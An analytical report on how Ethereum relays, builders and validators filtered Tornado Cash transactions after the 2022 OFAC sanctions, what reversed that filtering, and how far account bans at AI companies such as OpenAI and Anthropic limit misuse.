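When OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, it listed addresses but did not clearly order Ethereum's block producers to exclude transactions involving them. Their behaviour since then is good evidence on whether voluntary filtering spreads beyond what the law clearly requires, and on what reverses it.

### The sanctions and the court cases

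Anyone can trace payments between addresses on Ethereum, but Tornado Cash breaks the trail. As Wahrstätter and colleagues describe it, a user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 or 10 ether, into a shared pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new address. A cryptographic proof shows that the user made one of the deposits without revealing which. This hides stolen money as effectively as it hides a donor's savings from strangers.

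On 8 August 2022, OFAC sanctioned the virtual currency mixer Tornado Cash. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's announcement, *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022), criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking group. OFAC had never before listed smart contracts that have no administrator.

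Other companies reacted at once. The website went offline, GitHub temporarily took down the project's source code, and Circle froze all the USDC in the pools. OFAC later clarified that the sanctions covered the copies of the program that the Tornado Cash organisation had deployed, not the open-source code itself, so GitHub had apparently removed more than the list required.

Six people sued the Treasury and lost in a Texas district court, but the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favor on 26 November 2024 in *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024). Levin, McDonald and colleagues explain in *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* that the relevant law lets OFAC block "property", and the judges found that immutable smart contracts, which nobody can change, aren't property.

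OFAC took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on 21 March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to the district court. *A Whirlwind of Change*, a commentary by the law firm Paul Hastings, reports that the Treasury argued the delisting made the case moot and stressed that the appeal judges had left open whether OFAC could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation. The plaintiffs replied three days later that OFAC could not avoid a judgment by delisting Tornado Cash, and in April the district court ruled in their favour.

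None of this settled whether a relay or validator has to screen transactions. The plaintiffs challenged OFAC's power to list the contracts, so the courts never had to decide what obligations block producers had to OFAC while the contracts were listed.

The delisting didn't clear the developers either. DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* notes that one of them, Roman Semenov, stayed on the sanctions list. US prosecutors had charged Semenov and a second developer, Roman Storm, in August 2023. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on the money-laundering and sanctions charges, so prosecutors could seek to retry him on those. A Dutch court had already convicted a third developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five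 years and four months in prison.

### How filtering reached four blocks in five

Some filtering began within weeks of the sanctions. Until mid-September 2022, miners made Ethereum's blocks, and the largest pool, Ethermine, had 22% of the computing power. Wahrstätter and colleagues found that Ethermine produced about 203 blocks a day containing Tornado Cash transactions before the sanctions and about 21 a day afterwards, a fall of almost 90%. The other large miners' numbers fell by 50% to 65%. Some decline would be expected because fewer people were using Tornado Cash, but Ethermine's larger drop suggests that it was also filtering.

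On 15 September 2022, Ethereum replaced miners with validators, a change known as the Merge, and MEV-Boost came into use. Flashbots, the firm that had created MEV-Boost, ran the largest relay, which applied sanctions filtering. The dashboard MEV Watch soon recorded a steep rise in filtering.

| Date | Share of blocks from filtering relays |
|---|---|
| Mid-October 2022 | 51% |
| Late October 2022 | 63% |
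| 21 November 2022 | 79% (the peak) |
| 14 February 2023 | 49% |
| 22 March 2023 | Under a third |
| 10 May 2023 | 27% |

The late October figure comes from The Block's *63% of Ethereum transaction blocks are now OFAC-compliant*. CoinDesk reported the February and March figures in separate 2023 articles. The last figure comes from The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%* (2023).

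Filtering rose because the use of MEV-Boost grew, not because one company after another decided to filter. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues, 2023) analysed every block from the Merge to the end of March 2023. Relays that declared a filtering policy already supplied more than 80% of MEV-Boost blocks at the start. MEV-Boost's share of all blocks then rose from around 20% on the day of the Merge to over 85% on 3 November.

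The share of all blocks that come from filtering relays is MEV-Boost's share of all blocks multiplied by the filtering relays' share of MEV-Boost blocks. It can therefore grow without any relay changing its policy. If filtering relays supply a constant 85% of MEV-Boost blocks, and MEV-Boost grows from 20% to 90% of all blocks, the filtering relays' share of all blocks grows from 17% to about 77%.

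Validators adopted MEV-Boost because it paid better. Heimbach and colleagues found that a MEV-Boost block at the 25th percentile generally earned its proposer more than a self-built block at the 75th. Most validators who installed it connected to the Flashbots relay. By Flashbots' own figures from that autumn, 85% of validators had added its relay, which had supplied 80% of MEV-Boost blocks since the Merge. Many small anonymous builders also sent their blocks there because it was at first the only relay that accepted blocks from any builder without requiring permission, according to Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) in *SoK*.

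A single firm's compliance decision reached most of Ethereum because thousands of validators wanted higher pay. The rule stayed the same while traffic moved to where it applied, whereas critics of filtering usually describe a rule that grows to cover more conduct. The same thing could happen with AI agents if most of them used one payment service with a cautious policy.

Heimbach and colleagues found that blocks that validators built themselves were about twice as likely as MEV-Boost blocks to contain a transaction involving a sanctioned address. Ethereum's designers had hoped that separating the builder from the validator would prevent censorship, because nobody can press a validator to reject a transaction it can't see. But the relays could see the transactions, so they made the decision instead.

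A few validators seem to have chosen to filter. Wahrstätter and colleagues found that two large staking companies, Bitcoin Suisse and Figment, proposed no block with a Tornado Cash deposit or withdrawal in the two months after the Merge. This is unlikely to be chance, because the staking pool Lido included such transactions in about 0.4% of its blocks, and at that rate Bitcoin Suisse would have proposed about 40 such blocks out of its 9,274. The two companies used different methods, with Bitcoin Suisse building nearly all its own blocks and Figment taking 96.8% of its blocks from outside builders through filtering relays.

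### Why filter without a clear duty?

Boss and Bodó (2025), in *Censorship-Resistance and Compliance Behavior in the Ethereum Consensus Mechanism*, observe that more and more block producers complied with the OFAC list even though the law did not clearly require it. The reasoning that leads a payment company to drop doubtful customers explains much of this. If *q* is the chance of a penalty for carrying sanctioned transactions and *L* is its size, an operator that cares only about money will filter when the expected penalty, *qL*, exceeds *r*, the revenue it loses by filtering. The law affects this decision only through *q* and *L*, so filtering can be the more profitable choice even for an operator that thinks it very unlikely that it has any duty to filter.

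Suppose a builder makes 4,000 blocks a day and could include a sanctioned transaction in 1.7% of them, about the average for MEV-Boost blocks in Heimbach and colleagues' data. If each of those blocks would earn it an extra $2, filtering costs it about $50,000 a year. If the penalty would be $10 million, the builder should filter whenever it thinks the chance of a penalty that year is above 0.5%, so it would filter even if its lawyers were 99% sure it would avoid one.

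Relays have even less financial reason to include sanctioned transactions. Heimbach and colleagues note that the design of MEV-Boost gives relays no revenue. If a relay earns nothing from a transaction, *r* is close to zero, and almost any legal risk is enough to justify filtering it.

In this model, two changes could reverse over-compliance. First, a court ruling or clear official guidance could lower *q*. If the builder's estimate fell from 1% to 0.1%, its expected penalty would fall from $100,000 to $10,000, and filtering would no longer pay. Second, customers could raise *r* by leaving operators that filter. If the builder lost another $100,000 a year this way, it would filter only when it put the chance of a penalty above 1.5%.

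But the model can't explain why relays such as Ultra Sound, which also had no built-in revenue, carried sanctioned transactions. Their operators may have thought that American law didn't apply to them, or cared about neutrality for its own sake. The model also leaves out that some operators may have filtered because they didn't want to help North Korea. Such operators would have filtered even with *q* at zero, and it would be unfair to call that over-compliance.

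### What the percentages count

The 79% peak means that 79% of blocks were closed to Tornado Cash users, whether or not any of them had a transaction waiting. Blocks from filtering relays are often called "OFAC-compliant", which suggests that a transaction was removed, but usually there was none to remove. Even at Ultra Sound, about 97% of blocks contained no sanctioned transaction.

MEV Watch relies on its staff's labels for relays and doesn't check what the blocks contain. It counts a relay as non-filtering if the staff don't know its policy, and a label can be out of date if a relay changes its policy without announcing it.

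Wahrstätter and colleagues checked the contents of blocks and concluded that at least 46% of all blocks in the two months after the Merge came from filtering operators. This is compatible with the higher figures of 63% and 79% because it is an average over a period when many validators weren't yet using MEV-Boost, and validators built 42% of the blocks themselves. The Flashbots relay alone carried 203,971 of the 443,831 blocks, which is also 46%, and about 80% of the blocks that came from outside builders.

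Heimbach and colleagues also checked the contents of blocks for transfers of ether or the main tokens to or from any sanctioned address, and found that every filtering relay had let some through.

| Relay | Declared policy at the time | Blocks with a sanctioned transaction | Share of the relay's blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flashbots | Filters | 1,451 | 0.21% |
| Eden | Filters | 81 | 0.32% |
| bloXroute Regulated | Filters | 254 | 0.82% |
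| Blocknative | Filters | 1,001 | 1.81% |
| Aestus | Does not filter | 35 | 1.08% |
| Ultra Sound | Does not filter | 3,289 | 3.31% |
| bloXroute Max Profit | Does not filter | 10,038 | 5.38% |
| Manifold | Does not filter | 1,012 | 14.36% |

Flashbots' filter worked fairly well, letting sanctioned transactions into about one block in 475. Blocknative's worked so poorly that sanctioned transactions appeared in its blocks more often than in those of Aestus, which had no filter. Aestus delivered only about 3,200 blocks, though, so its rate is less certain.

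The largest gaps came after OFAC changed its list. OFAC added new Ethereum addresses on 8 November 2022, and Flashbots updated its copy two days later. OFAC changed the list again on 1 February 2023, and Flashbots' copy still didn't include those changes three months later. Yang and colleagues found that before 8 November, Flashbots was the only one of the four relays claiming compliance that had let no sanctioned transactions through. Afterwards, all four accepted transactions with newly listed addresses, including the contract for Tornado Cash's own token. This explains why Wahrstätter and colleagues, who looked only for deposits and withdrawals and stopped in mid-November, found no leaks at Flashbots.

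These leaks make it less plausible that relays filtered because they strongly feared punishment. Liability for sanctions violations is strict, so if relays had a duty to screen, each of those 1,451 blocks could have been a violation. A firm that took this seriously would presumably have checked the list every day. The operators may have wanted mainly to show good faith, or they may just have been careless. Boss and Bodó conclude that the arrangement seems to compromise both neutrality and compliance, since filtering that depends on which operator handles a block treats transactions unevenly and doesn't effectively keep sanctioned ones out.

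Measurements of the same month can also disagree. The March 2023 article put the filtering share at under a third on the 22nd, while Heimbach and colleagues put it at just over 45% at the end of the month. Their figure covers only MEV-Boost blocks. The equivalent share of all blocks is about 40%, which closes only part of the gap. The direction of the trend is well established, but differences of a few percentage points between sources mean little.

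### Why the share fell in 2023

The fall from 79% to 27% took less than six months. The common explanations are new relays, community pressure, profit, and the removal of Tornado Cash from the sanctions list.

Filtering declined while the sanctions were still in force and nobody knew whether the courts would overturn them. The filtered share had fallen to 27% 18 months before the appeal ruling and almost two years before OFAC delisted Tornado Cash in March 2025, so the delisting can't explain the decline. Filtering on this scale can therefore recede without a change in the law.

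Validators kept using MEV-Boost, which produced between 85% and 94% of blocks on all but one day from early November 2022 to the end of March 2023. Filtering declined as the mix of relays changed. Flashbots' share of MEV-Boost blocks fell from well over half to 23%, while two non-filtering relays, Ultra Sound and GnosisDAO's Agnostic, grew quickly from the start of 2023. By May, over 60% of validators were using relays that didn't filter, according to The Block.

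Validators who wanted MEV-Boost's income without its filtering needed new relays. Flashbots had made these easier to start by publishing its own relay's code. The Defiant, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Flashbots did so the day after confirming that it would comply with the sanctions. Hasu, a pseudonymous strategist at Flashbots, said at the time that the aim was to encourage competition. Ten of the eleven relays that Heimbach and colleagues studied ran on versions of Flashbots' code. Flashbots felt unable to stop filtering, but it helped others offer an unfiltered service, which it might not have done if it had wanted to protect its market.

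The effect of community pressure is harder to assess. Some validators gave up income by boycotting MEV-Boost. One said on Twitter that doing so was "less profitable" but that people needed to make a stand. There can't have been many of them, since MEV-Boost kept growing. Hasu blamed the high share of filtered blocks on the community's inaction. Pressure may have had more effect once the new relays were running, because validators could then respond by adding a line to a configuration file instead of giving up income.

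Profit worked in the same direction at that point. MEV-Boost picks the highest bid from all the relays a validator has connected to, so adding one more relay can only raise the best bid. A validator who cared nothing about neutrality would still have wanted to add Ultra Sound. (MEV Watch also urges validators to disconnect from filtering relays, and says that this costs nothing. That is less certain, because a validator who disconnects will lose money whenever a filtering relay has the best bid.)

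Boss and Bodó trained a classifier to predict which blocks contained sanctioned transactions, which provides some evidence on whether profit determined if individual transactions were included. The most useful predictors were the relay and builder that handled the block, and the time. The block's value helped little, which suggests that operators followed fixed policies even when a block was worth more. This evidence is weak because the classifier missed 71% of the blocks that contained sanctioned transactions. It also doesn't show why validators picked the relays they did.

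The public data can't separate the effects of new relays, pressure and profit any further, because all three were at work in the same months and each probably depended on the others. Separating them would require knowing when and why each validator changed its list of relays. It would help to compare validators who only added a non-filtering relay with those who also removed Flashbots, since profit explains adding a relay but not removing one.

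### Builders moved the other way

While the relay figures improved, builders were filtering more. By an Ethereum Foundation researcher's count, builders judged to be filtering made about 25% of MEV-Boost blocks in November 2022 and 72% about a year later. A relay can deliver only the blocks it receives, so even a neutral relay can't add a sanctioned transaction that a builder has left out. MEV Watch's number alone therefore made the problem look nearly over in 2023.

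Filtering may have spread among builders without any new legal fear. Builders often send the same block to several relays. Yang and colleagues found that beaverbuild, one of the largest builders, used Flashbots, bloXroute Max Profit and bloXroute Regulated, two of which filtered. If a block contains a sanctioned transaction, filtering relays reject the whole block. Suppose 5% of validators connect only to filtering relays, and a winning block earns the builder $5. Including the transaction then costs the builder an average of 25 cents in lost sales, so the builder loses money if the transaction adds only 20 cents. The builder could make two versions of each block, but that takes time, and builders have only seconds to compete. A filter in one layer can therefore spread to the next because it is easier to make one block that every relay will accept.

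This explanation predicts that builders would filter less as non-filtering relays grew, but they filtered more, so something else must have outweighed the effect. The charges against Storm and Semenov in August 2023 may have made American firms more nervous, although prosecutors had accused the two of running Tornado Cash, not of making blocks. Or the market may have shifted towards a few builders that happened to filter. With so few large builders, one company's decision could move the total by twenty percentage points or more.

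The bloXroute Max Profit relay began to filter in December 2023, sixteen months after the sanctions, according to Boss and Bodó. Until then, bloXroute had offered validators a choice between its Regulated relay, for compliance, and Max Profit, for the best price. Max Profit had carried more blocks with sanctioned transactions than any other relay in Heimbach and colleagues' data. Its switch shows that the gains of early 2023 depended on a few firms choosing not to filter, and any of them could change its policy without asking its users.

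### Many filtering relays, few blocked transactions

In late August 2026, MEV Watch attributed 5,907 of one day's 15,287 deliveries (38.6%) to filtering relays. Filtering therefore appears to have regained much of the share it lost after 2022. The designers of FOCIL, Ethereum's planned system of inclusion lists, wrote in 2026 that very few transactions are now censored, which can be true even with that many deliveries coming from filtering relays.

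One reason is that the 2026 figure counts relay deliveries, whereas news reports gave the 2022 and 2023 figures as shares of all Ethereum blocks. At that time only about 5% of MEV-Boost blocks came through more than one relay, so counting deliveries gave nearly the same result as counting blocks. In August 2026 relays made 15,287 deliveries of about 6,485 blocks, or 2.4 deliveries per block. MEV Watch argues that the double-counting cancels out because it affects both the numerator and the denominator. That is true only if blocks from filtering and neutral relays are repeated equally often. A block with a sanctioned transaction can come only through neutral relays, so it will tend to have fewer deliveries than a block that every relay accepts.

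The same tables limit how many blocks can have depended on a filtering relay. Assuming that the two tables cover the same blocks, the largest neutral relay, Ultra Sound, delivered 4,389 of the 6,485. At most 2,096 blocks, or 32%, can therefore have come only through filtering relays. The true number is probably well below that, because other neutral relays will have delivered some of those 2,096.

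bloXroute's two relays now make 94% of filtering deliveries. Flashbots, which once carried almost half of all Ethereum blocks, made only 2.3% of all deliveries, filtering or not. If bloXroute's Max Profit relay had kept its old policy, the filtering share for August 2026 would have been 26%, about the same as in May 2023. Most of the apparent rebound may therefore result from one company's decision.

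A second reason is that far fewer transactions now match the filters. Tornado Cash used to account for most of the Ethereum addresses on OFAC's list. A relay that applies the current list should let transactions with Tornado Cash's contracts through and block only those involving the people and groups still listed. Few transactions involve their listed addresses, particularly since a criminal can create a new address for free.

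A transaction needs only one block to include it. If 38.6% of blocks excluded it, and the blocks were independent, it would wait 1.6 blocks on average, or about 20 seconds. The FOCIL proposal describes what happens to transactions, whereas MEV Watch describes the routes that blocks take.

It is unclear how much filtering remains. MEV Watch still gives Tornado Cash as the main example of what filtering relays exclude, well over a year after the delisting. A relay may have kept blocking the delisted addresses. Flashbots took more than three months to add some new addresses in 2023, and firms have less reason to hurry when removing them, since they aren't fined for blocking too much. An easy check would be to see whether Tornado Cash deposits appear regularly in blocks from bloXroute Regulated after 21 March 2025. If they do, the relay has updated its list.

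Relay labels also give no information about builders, which now matter more. The builders Titan and Quasar made 74% of MEV-Boost blocks on that day in August 2026, and Titan alone made 54%. If Titan began filtering, it would keep sanctioned transactions out of more blocks than all the filtering relays together could. *Price of Censorship* reported that public dashboards put the share of builders that filtered at about 35% in early 2026. If that figure is comparable with the earlier 72%, the share has roughly halved.

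The delisting may have caused some of that fall, and so may the appeal ruling. Both came between the two measurements and gave operators a clear reason to stop filtering. There was also considerable turnover among the leading builders over the same two years. Separating these causes would take more than two measurements, such as daily figures for each builder in the weeks before and after the delisting on 21 March 2025. A sudden drop at that date would suggest the delisting was responsible, while a gradual decline would suggest changes in the market.

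## Does filtering stop the activity it targets?

When an Ethereum builder leaves out a sanctioned transaction, the transaction stays pending, and another builder may include it seconds later. Such filtering stops a transaction only if builders leave it out of almost every block or the sender gives up. Tornado Cash lost about nine-tenths of its activity in 2022 even though its transactions still reached the ledger, so most of the fall must have had other causes.

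### The arithmetic of partial filtering

Suppose a share *c* of blocks refuses a transaction, and let *T* be the average number of blocks until it gets in. The sender always waits for at least one block. With probability *c* that block refuses the transaction, which puts the sender back at the start with another *T* blocks to wait on average. So *T* = 1 + *cT*, which gives *T* = 1/(1 − *c*). The chance that the transaction is still waiting after *n* blocks is *c* multiplied by itself *n* times. At 12 seconds per block, the waits are:

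| Share of blocks that refuse | Average wait | Chance of still waiting after 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 seconds | Almost zero |
| 79% (the 2022 peak) | 57 seconds | 0.3% |
| 90% | 2 minutes | 7% |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 78% |
| 99.9% | 3 hours 20 minutes | 98% |

To hold up a transaction for a day on average, filters would have to cover all but one block in 7,200.

The formula assumes that the filtering share stays constant, that every 12-second slot produces a block, and that every block built without a filter has room for the transaction at the fee offered. It also counts a full 12 seconds for the first block, although a transaction sent at a random moment waits about six on average. The weakest assumption is that each block is filtered independently of the one before, since one large builder can win many blocks in a row.

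Competition between builders can shorten the wait. *Expanding Mempool Perspectives*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how small builders collected the Tornado Cash transactions that others refused and included them in batches. Suppose a filtering builder bids $10 for a block and a small neutral builder can only afford $9. If each refused transaction adds 25 cents in fees, the neutral builder can win the block once it has collected five. This works less well for a rarely used service, because its users wait longer for enough fees to build up.

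It also depends on some builders staying neutral. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a study for the New York Fed, found that some large builders began to filter after a US court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. Two builders then produced over half of the blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions. If both had also started filtering, the average wait would have roughly doubled or worse.

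### Measured delays and leaks

Wahrstätter and colleagues measured the time between each transaction's first appearance on the network and the block that included it. Tornado Cash transactions waited 15.8 seconds on average in August 2022 and 29.3 seconds in November. Ordinary transactions that paid similar fees and entered the same blocks waited 8.7 seconds in November.

The November comparison is the better measure of filtering, because Ethereum changed how it made blocks in September and ordinary transactions slowed down too. The comparison gives an extra delay of 20.6 seconds, or 1.7 blocks, which matches the formula's result if about 63% of blocks exclude the targeted transactions. MEV Watch's figure reached 79% that month, but some filters let targeted transactions through. The measurements also miss transactions that users sent privately to builders. In a later sample, these probably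 made up 16.8% of Tornado Cash transactions, compared with 3.5% of all transactions.

*Estimating inclusion delays for censored transactions*, another forum post, covers one day, 1 February 2023, when 133 of about a million transactions came from sanctioned addresses. Their median wait was 23 seconds, compared with 9.65 seconds for similar transactions, and the median extra delay was 11.4 seconds, or one block. The mean wait was 40 seconds because a few transactions waited much longer. The post calls the mean misleading because congestion slows everyone's transactions. But the median doesn't reflect the long waits, which matter most to someone with a deadline. A late trade on a decentralised exchange can fail, while a Tornado Cash withdrawal works just as well a minute later.

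Boss and Bodó also counted the sanctioned transactions that got through. The average relay included them in 2.95% of its blocks, the average builder in 1.08% and the average validator in 1.58%. The figures probably differ because they average over operators of very different sizes, and the less active ones tended to carry relatively more sanctioned transactions. We can't tell from these figures how many transactions the filters stopped, because for most of the other blocks there were no sanctioned transactions to filter out.

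### When a delay becomes a ban

The arithmetic so far assumes that validators accept each other's blocks. For the case where they don't, Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that once more than half of validators censor directly, nobody can rely on the chain to record a transaction within a set time, even if messages between validators travel instantly.

The proof compares censoring validators with validators controlled by an attacker. If a validator ignores every block that contains an unwanted transaction, nobody can tell from its behaviour whether it is obeying a sanctions list or attacking the network. Earlier research showed that a chain can't guarantee that it will keep processing transactions if attackers control more than half of its validators, so the same limit applies to censors.

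Filtering at 79% of blocks didn't keep transactions out permanently because validators who took blocks from filtering relays still voted for other people's blocks. A transaction left out of 60% of blocks waits 30 seconds on average, but 60% of validators can keep it out permanently by refusing to build on any block that contains it. Brownworth and colleagues saw no apparent effort by validators to reject such blocks, though they did not study this in detail. Boss and Bodó note that validators who refuse to vote risk a penalty.

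### Why Tornado Cash lost most of its users

Wahrstätter and colleagues counted 16,347 deposits and withdrawals in July 2022 and 1,630 in October, a fall of 90%. Brownworth and colleagues estimate that transactions fell by about 72%. In *Crypto privacy after sanctions*, Wu and Bear (2026) estimate that daily transactions fell by 97% for the main version of the program. The estimates probably differ because they cover different periods and pools, but all show a steep fall. Brownworth and colleagues also found no sign that the market had expected the sanctions, which makes it more likely that the announcement caused the fall.

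A delay of 20 seconds explains little of this collapse. Careful users leave their money in the pool for much longer anyway, because a quick withdrawal is easier to trace. The collapse also began in August, before relays were filtering most of Ethereum's blocks. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, found that within a month activity had fallen by more than 90% on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon too. These blockchains have their own validators, so filtering on Ethereum can't explain the drop there.

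Several other things changed at about the same time:

- *The website went offline.* The program still worked, but people had to interact with it directly, which Wahrstätter and colleagues think most users may have been unable to do.
- *GitHub took down the code.* This made it harder to put up a copy of the website, but it was temporary, so it can't explain why use stayed low for years.
- *Circle froze the USDC in the pools.* This trapped some people's money but directly affected few transactions. Bitquery's *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an analysis by a blockchain data firm, counts 293,472 deposits on Ethereum between 2019 and August 2026, of which only 1,286 were in USDC.
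- *Middlemen quit.* Many users pay a "relayer", unrelated to MEV-Boost's relays, to submit their withdrawals. Bitquery found that three of the largest stopped within days of the sanctions and that seven of the top ten never returned.
- *People had reason to fear prosecution.* Dutch police arrested a developer within days of the announcement.

OFAC sanctioned Blender.io, a mixer run like a company, three months before Tornado Cash. Wahrstätter and colleagues found no deposits to or withdrawals from Blender.io after it was sanctioned. They attribute this to the removal of its website, not to blockchain filtering. Tornado Cash had no operator that could shut down the program, so its use never fell to zero.

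Some indirect evidence suggests that fear drove users away. Wu and Bear found that the share of Tornado Cash depositors whose money came from centralised exchanges fell from about 14% to under 3%. These users would have been easy to identify, because exchanges usually know their customers' names, but exchanges may also have blocked their transfers. Wu and Bear also report that daily transactions across all Ethereum privacy services fell by 48%, and argue that legal uncertainty scared people away from the whole sector. But that total includes Tornado Cash, so it would have fallen sharply even if every other service had kept its users.

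The causes also reinforced each other. A mixer hides each user among all the others, so every person who left made it less useful to those who stayed. Nobody can therefore neatly separate the effect of the website from the effect of fear, but the evidence suggests that block filtering contributed little to the fall. Brownworth and colleagues likewise found that users reacted most strongly to the sanctions, builders less and validators least.

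### Did the sanctions stop the criminals?

OFAC's main target was money laundering, so a fall in total use of Tornado Cash doesn't show that the sanctions worked. Wu and Bear cite a 2025 study that found attackers still used Tornado Cash in 78% of Ethereum-related security incidents up to mid-2025. They also report that the most sophisticated criminals had largely abandoned mixers by then. Both could be true if the biggest thieves left but smaller ones kept using Tornado Cash. Neither finding suggests that the sanctions stopped much laundering, though the sanctions may have made it more expensive.

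Boss and Bodó found that the average number of transactions rose from about 38 in the 20 days before OFAC listed an address to 46 in the 20 days after. They found no significant change over 50 days. They suggest that owners may have been rushing to move their money before operators updated their filters, but say this needs more research.

Many mixer users seem to have moved from Tornado Cash to a rival called Railgun. By 2025, Railgun handled about 70% of the Ethereum mixer transactions that Wu and Bear counted, and Tornado Cash handled 25%. Since 2023, Railgun has checked deposits against lists of stolen and sanctioned funds. A regulator might reasonably count this as a success, because people who wanted privacy moved to a service that tries to keep criminals out, but it would be a failure if the filter's only purpose was to reduce the use of mixers.

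### Did activity return after the delisting?

Denton's case for controlling agents' access to money depends partly on the controls being reversible. OFAC's removal of Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025 offers a test of reversibility because the program itself had not changed.

Cristodaro and colleagues followed all three blockchains until 19 June 2025 and report "no observable resurgence" after the delisting, although their abstract describes a limited, partial recovery. They argue that removing the legal threat was not enough to bring users back, because users had lost confidence and the shrunken pools offered less privacy.

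Bitquery's longer record, which covers only Ethereum, shows a substantial recovery. These are its figures for the ether pools:

| Quarter | Deposits | Ether deposited |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022, before the sanctions | 22,498 | 609,614 |
| October–December 2022 | 3,004 | 63,200 |
| January–March 2025, delisting on 21 March | 4,398 | 61,573 |
| April–June 2025 | 9,520 | 195,035 |
| October–December 2025 | 17,488 | 323,238 |
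| April–June 2026 | 13,260 | 174,869 |

Deposits more than doubled in the quarter in which Cristodaro and colleagues saw no resurgence. Their raw data nearly match Bitquery's. They list about 201,800 ether deposits up to 19 June 2025, and Bitquery's quarterly counts add up to about 203,100 by the end of that month. They may have seen no resurgence because even a doubling looks small on a chart that also shows the peaks of 2021 and 2022. Three months was also too short to conclude that users would never return.

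The timing suggests that the delisting caused much of the rise. Bitquery found that deposits rose by 69% in April 2025, the first full month afterwards, and the number of depositing wallets rose by 134%. The appeal court's ruling four months before the delisting had produced no comparable jump, so users seem to have waited for OFAC to change the list.

But a small group now appears to account for more of the activity. Since the delisting, about a third fewer wallets have made deposits than before the sanctions, and the 100 largest depositors have supplied 42% of the ether, up from 24%. July 2026 had the most deposits of any month on record, 11,419, but about 65% of them were of the smallest size, 0.1 ether, and these made up only 0.6% of the ether deposited. One person can control many wallets, so these figures don't show how many people are involved.

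Some of the returning activity was also criminal. According to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026), a surge on 23 July came largely from the thief who robbed Drift, who put $44 million through the mixer in under two hours.

Lifting the sanctions therefore brought activity back quickly but didn't restore the large number of occasional users. Similarly, if a government cut agents off from a payment service for two years, it could reopen the service in a day, but small businesses that had found alternatives might not come back. Denton's idea of starting with small payment limits carries less of this risk because honest users would never have to leave.

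Future data on Tornado Cash will be harder to interpret. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 the Foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money because the cryptography behind it is weak. If activity falls again, the cause may be this warning rather than the law.

### Stablecoin freezes

Once a stablecoin freeze takes effect, it doesn't depend on how many builders cooperate. In the formula, *c* is 1 and the wait is endless unless the issuer lifts the freeze.

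Wu and colleagues found that the issuers of USDT and USDC froze more than $1.5 billion on Ethereum between November 2017 and August 2025. At least 7.3% of the sanctioned USDT addresses and 18.7% of the sanctioned USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect.

These are percentages of addresses, not of money. If an owner moved $999,999 out of an address and left one dollar behind, the address would not count as empty, even though freezing it achieved almost nothing. Some owners may also have emptied their addresses long before the freeze for ordinary reasons. To measure how well freezes work, researchers would need to know how much of the money linked to each crime was still in the address when the issuer froze it.

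The difference between the two issuers might be due to Circle's policy of waiting until it is legally required to act. But they may also receive different kinds of cases, so the figures don't prove that waiting for a court let more money escape.

Despite these gaps, freezes have clearly immobilised a lot of money, which Ethereum's block filters never did. But an issuer can freeze only its own token, so it can't freeze money that the owner has already exchanged for something else.

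### Account bans at AI companies

There is much less evidence about AI. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse they have caught, which show that they can find and ban organised groups. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted over roughly nine months in seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud and surveillance. Anthropic banned the accounts in every case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes how the company banned a group of Russian accounts that promoted a supposed research institute.

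Banning accounts interrupts an operation's use of one company's model, but it doesn't necessarily end the operation. In October 2024, OpenAI wrote about a Russian influence operation called "Stop News." OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how, a year later, the company banned more accounts whose users were trying to make content for the same operation. The people behind it had also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools.

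Using several models is fairly common among groups that misuse AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company increasingly caught groups that appeared to use more than one. Its February 2026 update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), adds that these groups may use different models at different stages of their work. A group that loses one account may therefore lose only part of its operation, and it already knows how to use an alternative.

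These reports can't show how much harm the bans prevented. A company usually loses sight of a user after a ban, so it can't tell whether they gave up, opened another account or switched to a competitor. It also can't count misuse it never noticed. Anthropic (2025) calls its safeguards "generally effective" but says that criminals continually look for ways around them. Testing whether the safeguards are effective would require an estimate of how many attempts succeeded.

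The published cases are also unlikely to be typical. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing ones with enough detail to assess the attackers' methods. These accounts are a tiny fraction of all those it bans, so they are weak evidence about the rest. A rise in bans would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean more misuse, better detection or the same people opening more accounts.

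The cases in the September 2026 report involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but only one involved the more powerful Fable or Mythos-class models. That case involved distillation, or training another model on Claude's outputs to copy its abilities. Tighter filters on the powerful models may have prevented other misuse, but fewer people may have had access to them, or Anthropic may have missed some cases.

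### How far users can move to open-weight models

The waiting-time formula also applies roughly to someone looking for an AI provider that won't refuse them. Suppose 79% of attempts fail and each takes two days, because the user has to open an account and set up the work again. The user needs nine or ten days on average to succeed, whereas an Ethereum transaction with the same failure rate takes 57 seconds. A ban can therefore be a real obstacle even if it covers only some providers. But it often comes after the user has completed some work with the account.

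No provider can withdraw an open-weight model once a user has downloaded it, so someone who already has a good enough one loses almost no time when a company bans them. For example, the surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service kept working on local models after Anthropic banned its developer.

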